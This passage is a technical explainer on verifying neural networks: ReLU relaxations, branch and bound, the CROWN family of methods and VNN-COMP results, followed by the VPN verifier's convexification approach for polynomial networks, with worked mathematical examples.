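A ReLU neuron is nonlinear only where its input changes sign, so a verifier can treat every stable neuron exactly. All the approximation comes from the unstable neurons, and complete verifiers remove it one neuron at a time.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a verifier has worked out that a neuron's input $h$ lies between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive. The output $g = \max(0, h)$ then satisfies

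$$g \ge 0, \qquad g \ge h, \qquad g \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(h - l).$$

The first two inequalities hold for any ReLU. The third keeps the output on or below the straight line between the two ends of the graph. Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Because all three are linear, a linear program can minimise the margin with every unstable neuron relaxed this way.

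On the interval $[-1, 1]$, the third inequality becomes $g \le (h+1)/2$. The gap is largest at $h = 0$, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to 0.5. In general, the largest gap is $-ul/(u-l)$, so the relaxation adds little error for a neuron that is only just unstable. For example, the interval $[-0.1, 1.9]$ is equally wide, but its largest gap is only 0.095.

The network that computes the maximum of two inputs shows what this error does to a bound. With both inputs in $[0, 1]$, its output is $h_1 + x_2$, where $h_1$ is a ReLU with input $x_1 - x_2$, which ranges over $[-1, 1]$. Interval propagation gave an upper bound of 2. The triangle gives

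$$h_1 + x_2 \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 1) + x_2 \;=\; \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 1) \;\le\; 1.5.$$

The bound reaches 1.5 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The real neuron outputs 0 there, but the relaxed one can output 0.5, which accounts for the whole overestimate. So the triangle relaxation narrowly fails to prove that the output is below 1.5.

Sometimes the relaxation is enough by itself. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with output $-\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, where $s = x_1 + x_2$ and both inputs lie in $[-2, 2]$. The task is to prove that the output always exceeds $-5$. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of $-8$. The triangle relaxation bounds the two ReLUs above by $(s+4)/2$ and $(-s+4)/2$, which add up to 4, so the output is at least $-4$, its true minimum. The proof needs no splitting, although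 both neurons are unstable.

### Splitting a neuron at zero

When the relaxation is too loose, the verifier splits an unstable neuron at zero, as in the earlier proof about the maximum network. The ReLU is 0 on $[-1, 0]$ and the identity on $[0, 1]$, so the error of 0.5 disappears in both cases and the verifier never has to split this neuron again. Once it has split all $k$ unstable neurons, at most $2^k$ linear programs remain, and the search ends.

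The search usually ends much earlier. Many cases have a positive lower bound while some of their neurons are still unstable, so the verifier can discard those cases without splitting them further. Fixing one neuron can also settle others. For example, if a neuron with input $x_1 - x_2$ is fixed as on, then $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0, so a neuron with input $x_1 - x_2 + 0.3$ must also be on.

A verifier could instead split the input set, for example by halving the range of one pixel. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If a neuron in the first layer weights them all equally, halving the range of one value narrows the range of the neuron's input by one part in 6,144. To halve the range of the neuron's input, the verifier would have to halve the range of every value, which produces $2^{3072}$ boxes. Splitting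 on the neuron itself takes two cases and removes its error completely. The advantage is largest for convolutional networks on images, where Bunel and colleagues report that earlier methods frequently failed.

### From Reluplex to branch and bound

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLUs. It starts with values that satisfy the linear constraints but may violate some of the ReLU relations, then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a neuron only if repeated repairs fail.

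Another early approach handed the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The usual encoding gives each unstable neuron a switch $\delta$:

$$g \ge 0, \quad g \ge h, \quad g \le u\,\delta, \quad g \le h - l\,(1 - \delta), \quad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $\delta = 0$, the third inequality forces $g$ to be 0 and the second then requires $h \le 0$. If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth together force $g = h$, so the encoding is exact. Mixed-integer solvers start by letting each $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. On the interval $[-1, 1]$, the last two inequalities are $g \le \delta$ and $g \le h + 1 - \delta$, and adding them gives $2g \le h + 1$, the upper edge of the triangle. The solver therefore starts from the triangle relaxation, and branching on $\delta$ splits the neuron at zero.

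Bunel and colleagues argued that most of these methods are versions of branch and bound. The methods differ in how they compute bounds, whether they split inputs or neurons, and how they choose the next split. These parts are therefore interchangeable, and the researchers combined the stronger ones into a verifier that was in some cases almost a hundred times faster than the previous best. They also introduced a quick-to-compute rule for choosing which neuron to split, which scores each unstable neuron by estimating how much splitting it would raise the lower bound.

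Solving the linear programs remained slow. Each case needs at least one, solving it takes longer as the network grows, and the solvers don't run well on graphics processors (GPUs), the hardware that made neural networks practical.

### Linear bounds on a GPU

CROWN, the first of a family of methods, replaces the linear program with a calculation that resembles running the network backwards. It starts at the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each unstable ReLU by a single straight line. If the neuron's coefficient would make the margin smaller when the neuron outputs more, a lower bound on the margin needs the upper line of the triangle. Otherwise it needs a line below the ReLU. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the method repeats this until it reaches the input. It ends with a linear function $a^\top x + b$ that lies below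 the margin on the whole box. The minimum of that function needs no solver. On a box with centre $z_0$ and radius $\epsilon$ it is

$$a^\top z_0 + b - \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

Any line through the origin with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU, so the verifier can choose the slope. The best choice depends on the property being proved. To prove that the maximum network's output is at least $x_1$, we need a lower bound on $h_1 + x_2 - x_1$. Replacing $h_1$ by $\alpha(x_1 - x_2)$ gives $(1-\alpha)(x_2 - x_1)$, which is at least $-(1-\alpha)$ on the unit square. The slope $\alpha = 1$ gives the exact minimum, 0, whereas $\alpha = 0$ gives $-1$. To prove that the output is at least $x_2$, the same calculation gives a lower bound of $-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ is best.

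Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, choose the slopes by gradient descent, a method now known as α-CROWN. If the bounds $l$ and $u$ on every hidden neuron stay fixed, this method is at best as good as the linear program, since it uses the same triangles. But those bounds come from the same backward calculation and depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so better slopes also shrink the triangles. A linear program cannot do this because $l$ and $u$ would become variables and the problem would no longer be linear. In their experiments, the optimised bounds could be tighter than those of the usual linear program, and the calculation was ten to a hundred times faster.

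Examining branches quickly matters more here than making few splits. Xu and colleagues tested classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an hour allowed for each property. On the hardest properties of their smallest network, a verifier based on linear programs examined 1,843 branches on average in 2,875 seconds, which is fewer than one a second. Their own verifier examined 96,755 in 634 seconds, or about 150 a second. On the deepest network, it cut the share of properties that ran out of time from 54% to 1.6%. Some of this gain comes from the hardware, because the older verifier could not use the GPU, but the new method is designed to take advantage of it by bounding hundreds of branches at once.

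### Why splitting every neuron may not be enough

When the verifier marks a neuron as on or off, fast bound propagation replaces the neuron with the matching linear function but still minimises the result over the whole input box, including the part where the neuron is in the opposite state. Linear programs do not have this problem.

Take one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and the margin

$$g(x) = 0.4 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

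Its true minimum is 0.4, so the property holds. Without splitting, the best slope gives a lower bound of $-0.1$. Suppose the verifier splits the first neuron, finds that neither case has a positive bound, and then splits the second neuron in both.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Margin in this case | Bound over the whole box | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $0.4$ | $0.4$ | $0.4$ |
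| on | off | $0.4 + 2x$ | $-1.6$ | $0.4$ |
| on | on | $1.4$ | $1.4$ | $1.4$ |
| off | on | $1.4 - 2x$ | $-0.6$ | no such input |

Two of the bounds are negative and there are no neurons left to split, so the verifier is stuck on a property that is true. In the second row it has forgotten that $x$ must be at least 0. The last row is worse, because no input can be below 0 and above 0.5 at the same time. (Splitting the second neuron first happens to prove this property, but a verifier can't count on finding a lucky order.)

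Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with neuron splits is incomplete for this reason if it uses only bound propagation. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that splitting every neuron was sufficient. Xu and colleagues bring back the linear program, with the split conditions as constraints, but only for cases that bound propagation cannot decide. In the example, the linear program has a minimum of 0.4 in the second row and no solution in the last row. Most cases never need the linear program, so the verifier keeps most of its speed.

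A later method, β-CROWN, builds the split conditions into the bound propagation. It gives each condition a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. In the second row the condition is $x \ge 0$, so subtracting $\beta x$ from the margin can only lower it, and $0.4 + (2 - \beta)x$ is still a valid lower bound wherever the condition holds. With $\beta = 2$ the bound is 0.4 on the whole box. The impossible case takes two multipliers:

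$$1.4 - 2x + \beta_1 x - \beta_2(x - 0.5).$$

If $\beta_1 = \beta_2 + 2$, the terms in $x$ cancel and leave $1.4 + 0.5\beta_2$. The verifier can make this arbitrarily large by increasing $\beta_2$, which shows that the case is empty. Gradient descent can tune the multipliers along with the slopes, so the whole computation runs on the GPU.

### What current verifiers can do

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs all tools on standard cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses fifteen times as many for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above with several refinements, won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). NeuralSAT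 came second and PyRAT third.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Vibecheck was new, and its two developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. The organisers conclude, as they did the year before, that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

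The results of α,β-CROWN on five benchmarks give an idea of the scale:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
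| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks are a good measure of progress because they come from the original Reluplex experiments, where some proofs took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within the limit. SuperSimple, a baseline that attacks the network and then tries bound propagation without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of them needed splitting.

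The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 network in the last row of the table has 138 million weights, but some of its properties let only a single pixel change, and then few neurons are unstable. One can also make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. If a neuron's input $t$ is always between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs $t$. The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-t) + 2$ has the same value, but both of its neurons are unstable. The Relusplitter benchmark contains existing networks modified in a similar way. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, while PyRAT solved 94.

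Another benchmark tests the worst case directly by encoding random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Four tools solved all 100 instances. This does not contradict the theory, since 100 variables is not many for a modern SAT solver, but it shows that the exponential growth starts later than one might expect.

The competition measures speed better than soundness. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark tests small vision transformers, and its proposers had removed the images that a strong attack could break. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten answers on other benchmarks that the organisers counted as incorrect. It may use a better method for transformers,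 or it may have a bug that this benchmark cannot reveal.

None of the benchmarks the organisers describe is a polynomial network, though some contain products. The transformers multiply signals in their attention layers, alongside other nonlinear functions. A power-grid benchmark adds quadratic and trigonometric formulas to a ReLU network to check the network's predictions against physical constraints. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances in that benchmark. An aerospace benchmark lists squaring among its operations, but all six instances had counterexamples, so it did not test whether tools can prove properties involving squares.

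### How accurate are the networks that can be verified?

A high score in the competition does not mean that ordinary networks are robust. One benchmark uses fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The best tools found counterexamples for 127 of its 180 instances and proved only 25. Researchers usually have to train networks specifically to be robust and feasible to verify.

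Another of the 2026 benchmarks uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. This method minimises a mixture of two losses, one measured on attacked images to keep the network accurate and one computed from interval bounds to make it easier to verify. Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for CIFAR-10 follow, with the radius given as the largest change allowed in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

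| Radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these classifiers as state of the art among networks with certified robustness. They are considerably less accurate than networks trained only for accuracy, which classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly. At the larger radius, the gap is more than 33 percentage points even on unperturbed images.

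At the smaller radius, the wide network has the lower verified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on too many images to establish which network is more robust. Depending on the undecided images, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the narrower network's from 66.04% to 72.62%. The competition took 60 instances from these networks and similar ones for TinyImageNet, deliberately including many slow instances. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with about six minutes for each.

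## How does branch and bound work on a polynomial network?

VPN (Verification of Polynomial Networks), a verifier built by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, splits the input box by cutting its widest side in half. It splits the input because neurons in a polynomial network have no on and off states to split on. If a neuron multiplies two signals $a$ and $b$, restricting $a$ to positive values leaves the product $ab$ as curved as before. VPN takes its main loop from Bunel and colleagues, who had said that their pseudocode would also work for networks that are not piecewise linear.

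Verifying a network by splitting its inputs is slow on images, so the verifier needs good bounds from the start. VPN computes these bounds from the margin's second derivatives, which exist everywhere because the margin is a polynomial.

### A convex function below the margin

Suppose the box has lower corner $l$ and upper corner $u$, so that pixel $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$. VPN adds a quadratic term to the margin $g$:

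$$g_\alpha(z) = g(z) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{d} (z_i - l_i)(z_i - u_i), \qquad \alpha \ge 0.$$

Inside the box, $z_i - l_i$ is never negative and $z_i - u_i$ is never positive, so each product is at most zero and $g_\alpha$ lies on or below $g$, with equality at the corners. The minimum of $g_\alpha$ is therefore a lower bound on the margin, and if $g_\alpha$ is convex, a descent method can find it without getting stuck in a local minimum.

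Whether $g_\alpha$ is convex depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives. A function is convex on a box if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in the box. The second derivative of $(z_i - l_i)(z_i - u_i)$ with respect to $z_i$ is 2, and its other second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian of $g_\alpha$ is

$$H_g(z) + 2\alpha I.$$

This raises every eigenvalue by $2\alpha$. So $g_\alpha$ is convex if

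$$\alpha \ge \max\left\{0,\; -\tfrac12 \min_{z \in [l,u]} \lambda_{\min}\big(H_g(z)\big)\right\},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. A margin that is already convex needs no correction, and one that curves downwards steeply needs a large one.

This technique, alpha-convexification, comes from αBB, a general method of global optimisation that Adjiman, Floudas and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *A Piecewise Convexification Method for Non-Convex Multi-Objective Optimization Programs with Box Constraints* (2022) uses the same term with $\alpha/2$ in front, so its threshold for $\alpha$ is twice as large. It also notes that once $\alpha$ is fixed, the error term depends only on the box. Researchers are still working on alternatives to the quadratic term, as in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization* (2026).

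### Bounding the curvature

To choose $\alpha$, VPN needs a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue over the whole box. It gets one by passing intervals through formulas for the derivatives. Each neuron in these networks follows the recursion $x^{(n)} = (w_n^\top z + 1)\,x^{(n-1)}$, so the product rule gives its gradient and Hessian:

$$\nabla x^{(n)} = x^{(n-1)} w_n + (w_n^\top z + 1)\,\nabla x^{(n-1)},$$

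$$\nabla^2 x^{(n)} = \nabla x^{(n-1)} w_n^\top + w_n \big(\nabla x^{(n-1)}\big)^\top + (w_n^\top z + 1)\,\nabla^2 x^{(n-1)}.$$

The recursion starts from $x^{(1)} = w_1^\top z$, which has gradient $w_1$ and zero Hessian. The margin's Hessian is a sum of the neurons' Hessians, each weighted by the difference between the two classes' output weights for that neuron. *The Effect of Hessian Evaluations in the Global Optimization αBB Method* (2013) discusses the advantages of deriving the Hessian symbolically before substituting intervals, and VPN uses this approach for a whole family of networks at once.

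For example, take a neuron of degree 3 that computes $x^{(3)} = z_1(z_2+1)^2$, with both inputs in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The recursion gives

$$\nabla x^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} z_2 + 1 \\ z_1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla^2 x^{(3)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2(z_2+1) \\ 2(z_2+1) & 2z_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Within the box, the off-diagonal entries range over $[1, 3]$ and the last diagonal entry ranges over $[-1, 1]$. Interval propagation therefore produces a matrix of intervals that contains the Hessian at every point in the box, and usually many matrices that are not the Hessian at any point in it.

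VPN replaces this infinite set by one matrix. Let $M$ contain the midpoints of the intervals, and let $r_{ij}$ be half the width of interval $ij$. The lower-bounding Hessian $L_H$ is $M$ with each row's sum of half-widths subtracted from its diagonal entry:

$$L_H = M - \mathrm{diag}\Big(\sum_j r_{1j},\; \dots,\; \sum_j r_{dj}\Big).$$

Its smallest eigenvalue is at most that of any matrix in the set. To see why, take such a matrix $H$ and a vector $v$. No entry of $H$ differs from the midpoint by more than $r_{ij}$, and $|v_i v_j|$ is at most $(v_i^2 + v_j^2)/2$, so

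$$v^\top H v \;\ge\; v^\top M v - \sum_{i,j} r_{ij}|v_i||v_j| \;\ge\; v^\top M v - \sum_i v_i^2 \sum_j r_{ij} \;=\; v^\top L_H v.$$

In the example, the half-widths add up to 1 in the first row and 2 in the second, which gives

$$L_H = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue is about $-3.562$. The true minimum over the box is about $-3.541$, at $z_1 = -0.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$, so the bound is very tight here. The bound loosens as the degree rises, because each layer passes wider intervals to the next.

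VPN simplifies this further by replacing the smallest eigenvalue of $L_H$ with the spectral radius $\rho$, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. No eigenvalue is below $-\rho$, so $\alpha = \rho/2$ is always large enough. This makes no difference in the example, because the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value is negative. If that eigenvalue were positive, $\alpha$ would be larger than necessary and the bound would be worse.

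How often this matters depends on the weights. The Hessian of a single product $(w^\top z)(v^\top z)$ has eigenvalues $w^\top v \pm \|w\|\|v\|$, and the rest are zero. If the two weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, as unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions tend to be, these two eigenvalues are almost equal in size and using the spectral radius loses little. If the vectors point in similar directions, the positive eigenvalue is much larger in size than the negative one, and using the spectral radius loses a lot.

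### Multiplying by a matrix without storing it

The power method finds the spectral radius $\rho$ by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $L_H$ and rescaling it to length 1. The component along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value grows fastest and eventually dominates, so the factor by which each multiplication stretches the vector approaches $\rho$. VPN multiplies twice per step because a negative eigenvalue would otherwise flip the vector's sign each time and keep it from converging.

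The size of the matrix is a problem for large images. STL10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel colour photographs, has $d = 27{,}648$ input values per image. The Hessian therefore has $d^2$ entries, about 764 million, and VPN would need a lower and an upper bound for each. But the power method only needs the product of the matrix with a vector, not the individual entries.

Unrolling the recursion for one neuron gives

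$$\nabla^2 x^{(N)} = \sum_{n=2}^{N} \delta_n \left( \nabla x^{(n-1)} w_n^\top + w_n \big(\nabla x^{(n-1)}\big)^\top \right), \qquad \delta_n = \prod_{m=n+1}^{N} (w_m^\top z + 1).$$

Every term is a number times a rank-one matrix, a column vector times a row vector. To multiply $ab^\top$ by $v$, one computes the number $b^\top v$ and scales $a$ by it, so the matrix $ab^\top$ never has to exist in memory. The interval bounds keep this form. If $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of $w_n$, the lower bound on the first matrix in each term is

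$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_n \nabla x^{(n-1)})\, (w^+)^\top + \mathcal{U}(\delta_n \nabla x^{(n-1)})\, (w^-)^\top,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the lower and upper interval bounds of each entry. The half-widths in $L_H$ take no extra machinery, since multiplying the lower and upper bound matrices by a vector of ones gives their row sums.

One multiplication takes time proportional to the degree times the number of inputs times the number of neurons. This product is about 2.8 million for a degree-4 network with 25 neurons on STL10, while the full matrix has 764 million entries.

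The same product would also give the smallest eigenvalue itself. All eigenvalues of $\rho I - L_H$ are non-negative and the largest is $\rho - \lambda_{\min}(L_H)$, so running the power method again on this matrix would give $\lambda_{\min}(L_H)$. VPN does not do this, although it would only roughly double a computation that VPN does once per rival class.

The method also covers some larger designs. To handle a convolutional network, VPN rewrites each convolution as an ordinary linear map. Some polynomial networks feed the output $x$ of one polynomial into another polynomial $y$, and the chain rule then splits the Hessian into two parts:

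$$\nabla^2_{zz}\, y = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} \nabla^2_{zz}\, x_j + J^\top \big(\nabla^2_{xx}\, y\big) J,$$

where $J$ contains the first derivatives of $x$ with respect to the image. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound the two parts separately and add the bounds. This is valid, but the directions in which the two parts curve downwards most may be quite different, so the sum can be too pessimistic.

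### A separate alpha for each input

A single $\alpha$ adds the same curvature in every direction, even if the margin curves downwards in only a few. VPN has a second version that gives each input its own $\alpha_i$. It relies on the fact that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This still holds after weighting the entries by positive numbers $s_i$, which leads to

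$$\alpha_i = \max\left\{0,\; -\tfrac12\Big(\mathcal{L}(h_{ii}) - \sum_{j \ne i} \max\{|\mathcal{L}(h_{ij})|, |\mathcal{U}(h_{ij})|\}\,\frac{s_j}{s_i}\Big)\right\},$$

where $h_{ij}$ are the entries of the Hessian. Any positive weights are valid, and the work on αBB found that the side lengths of the box give better results than equal weights.

Neither version is always better. In the experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the single $\alpha$ gave tighter bounds for degrees below 5. This is probably because the second version bounds the absolute values neuron by neuron before adding them, so curvatures of opposite sign cannot cancel. Suppose two neurons of degree 2 are identical but have opposite output weights. Their contributions to the margin cancel. They also cancel in $L_H$, because the Hessians are constant and their midpoints cancel, but the second version counts both in full.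 At higher degrees, the interval widths make up more of $L_H$, and widths never cancel, which would explain why the single $\alpha$ loses its advantage.

### The search

VPN checks the rival classes one at a time, starting with the one that scores highest on the original image. For each rival it computes $\alpha$ on the starting box and then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the box with the lowest lower bound and cut its widest side in half.
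2. On each half, run projected gradient descent on $g$. Every point it visits gives an upper bound on the minimum, and a point where the margin is zero or negative is a counterexample, which ends the search.
3. On each half, run projected gradient descent on $g_\alpha$ to get a lower bound.
4. Discard the half if its lower bound is positive, and otherwise add it to the list.

If the list becomes empty, the network is robust against that rival. The value of $\alpha$ stays valid throughout, because every Hessian in a smaller box also occurs in the starting box. Reusing it saves time, but for degree 3 and above, recomputing $\alpha$ would often give a smaller value and so a tighter bound, since the second derivatives vary less on a small box.

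Step 3 needs some care. Descent approaches the minimum of $g_\alpha$ from above, so if it stops early, the reported value is slightly too high for a lower bound. Convexity offers a cheap correction. At whatever point $z$ the descent stops, the tangent plane lies below $g_\alpha$, so

$$\min_{y \in [l,u]} g_\alpha(y) \;\ge\; g_\alpha(z) + \min_{y \in [l,u]} \nabla g_\alpha(z)^\top (y - z),$$

and each coordinate of the second minimum can be solved separately by moving $y_i$ to one end of its range. VPN's pseudocode uses the value from the descent directly. The power method has a similar weakness, since it approaches $\rho$ from below and may return an $\alpha$ that is very slightly too small. Both errors shrink as the methods run longer, but a strictly sound implementation would have to account for them.

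### A worked example

Suppose the margin is $g(z) = 0.2 + z_1^2 - z_1 z_2$ and both inputs lie in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. For a fixed $z_2$, the margin is smallest at $z_1 = z_2/2$, where it equals $0.2 - z_2^2/4$. The minimum over both inputs is therefore 0.1375, at $(0.25, 0.5)$ and $(-0.25, -0.5)$. Since this is positive, the network is robust.

Bounding each term by its own interval puts $z_1^2$ at no less than 0 and $z_1 z_2$ at no more than 0.25, so the lower bound is $-0.05$. The Hessian is the same everywhere:

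$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 1 \pm \sqrt2 \approx 2.414 \text{ and } -0.414.$$

With a single $\alpha$, the convexified margin is

$$g_\alpha(z) = 0.2 - 0.5\alpha + (1+\alpha)z_1^2 - z_1z_2 + \alpha z_2^2,$$

and its minimum is $0.2 - 0.5\alpha$, at the origin. The bound on the whole box depends on how we choose the correction:

| Method | Correction | Lower bound |
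|---|---|---|
| Intervals, term by term | none | $-0.05$ |
| Exact smallest eigenvalue | $\alpha = 0.207$ | $0.096$ |
| Separate alphas | $\alpha_1 = 0,\ \alpha_2 = 0.5$ | $0.075$ |
| Spectral radius | $\alpha = 1.207$ | $-0.404$ |

The exact eigenvalue and the separate alphas prove the property immediately. The spectral radius, which VPN uses with a single $\alpha$, gives the worst bound in the table, because the positive eigenvalue is almost six times as large as the negative one.

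Splitting repairs this quickly. Both sides have the same length, so let VPN start with $z_1$. (The published pseudocode splits the starting box before it computes any bounds, so the search would really begin here.) By symmetry, both halves have a lower bound of $-0.147$. Splitting $z_2$ as well gives four boxes. On $[0, 0.5] \times [0, 0.5]$ the convexified margin is

$$0.2 + 2.207z_1^2 - z_1z_2 + 1.207z_2^2 - 0.604(z_1 + z_2),$$

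with a minimum of 0.033 near $(0.213, 0.338)$. The opposite box, where both inputs are negative, has the same bound. On the two boxes where the inputs have opposite signs, the bound is 0.109. All four bounds are positive, so the property is proved.

Interval bounds start closer to zero but improve more slowly. On the two boxes where the inputs have the same sign, the interval bound is still $-0.05$, so both need another split.

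In the same example, if descent on $[0, 0.5] \times [0, 0.5]$ stopped at $(0.2, 0.3)$, it would return 0.035, which is above the true minimum of 0.033. The tangent-plane correction lowers this to 0.013, which is a valid lower bound and still positive.

### Why the search ends

If side $i$ of a box has length $w_i$, the product $(z_i - l_i)(u_i - z_i)$ is largest in the middle, where it equals $w_i^2/4$. So $g_\alpha$ lies below $g$ by at most

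$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^2,$$

and the lower bound is at most this far below the true minimum on the box. Halving every side reduces this limit to a quarter, while the error of interval bounds typically falls only by half. This is visible in the polynomial $x^2 - x + 0.3$ on $[0, 1]$ from the first section, which took fifteen pieces to prove with intervals. The second derivative is 2, so the spectral radius gives $\alpha = 1$. The bound on the whole interval is $-0.2$, but on each half it is 0.019, so two pieces are enough.

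Cutting the widest side guarantees that boxes shrink in every direction. Let $W$ be the length of the widest side. At most $d$ sides are longer than $W/2$, and each cut shortens one of them to $W/2$ or less, so after at most $d$ cuts every side is at most $W/2$ long. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove that the length of the widest side keeps decreasing. That does not by itself show that the length goes to zero, because a decreasing sequence of positive numbers can have a positive limit, but the counting argument does.

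If the minimum margin is positive, every box becomes small enough to discard after finitely many cuts, and the search ends with a proof. If the minimum is negative, the boxes around the minimiser eventually become so small that every point in them is a counterexample, so the search must find one. VPN is therefore complete. But completeness is a weak guarantee, because branch and bound with interval bounds is complete for the same reason and verified no images in the researchers' comparison.

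When the minimum margin is exactly zero, the search needs a tolerance to be sure of ending. Robustness fails here because the rival class ties with the correct one at some point. VPN stops once the best upper and lower bounds are within $10^{-6}$ of each other, then reports that the property holds if the upper bound is positive. For example, if the margin is $(z - \tfrac13)^2$ on $[0, 1]$, descent gets very close to $\tfrac13$ but may never reach it exactly. The upper bound can then remain slightly positive, and VPN would report that the property holds when it doesn't. A "verified" result under this stopping rule therefore only guarantees that the minimum is above $-10^{-6}$. This probably matters little in practice, since rounding errors in the class scores may well be of similar size. Reporting such cases as undecided would keep the verifier sound.

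### What splitting costs in many dimensions

For a perturbation radius $\epsilon$, no side of the starting box is longer than $2\epsilon$, so the lower bound on that box is at most $\alpha d\epsilon^2$ below the true minimum. A small radius keeps $d\epsilon^2$ small even for large images. It is 0.53 for 784 pixels and a radius of 0.026, and 0.43 for STL10's 27,648 inputs and a radius of 1/255. At a radius of 8/255, the STL10 value rises to 27. If the true minimum is larger than $\alpha d\epsilon^2$, VPN can prove the property without splitting the box.

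If it is smaller, splitting helps very little. One cut reduces one term $w_i^2$ to a quarter of its value. For a box with equal sides around a 784-pixel image, this lowers the sum by about 0.1%. To halve the sum, VPN has to cut 523 different pixels, which produces $2^{523}$ boxes if none can be discarded along the way.

This can happen even with a very simple margin. Take

$$g(z) = \frac{d}{8} + \sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2$$

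with every input in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. It is convex and its minimum is obviously $d/8$. But every eigenvalue of its Hessian is 2, so the spectral radius gives $\alpha = 1$. Each uncut input then lowers the bound by $1/4$ and each input cut once lowers it by $1/32$. By symmetry, all boxes with the same number of cuts have the same bound, and it becomes positive only after VPN has cut more than $4d/7$ of the inputs. For 784 inputs that means 449 cuts and $2^{449}$ boxes. With the exact smallest eigenvalue, $\alpha$ would be 0 and the first bound would be exact.

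A better $\alpha$ fixes this failure, but minimising a quadratic over a box is still NP-hard. Alexandr and colleagues avoid splitting by solving a system of polynomial equations, but the standard upper bound on the number of solutions also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Branch and bound might also work better if it split the network's weighted sums instead of pixels. A network with $N$ steps and $k$ neurons depends on the image only through the $Nk$ sums $w_n^\top z$, so a network of degree 2 with 16 neurons depends on just 32 numbers. Splitting the range of one of these sums could change the margin's bounds far more than splitting the range of one pixel. But the pieces would no longer be boxes, and VPN's quadratic term and interval bounds both rely on boxes.

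## What has been verified on polynomial networks?

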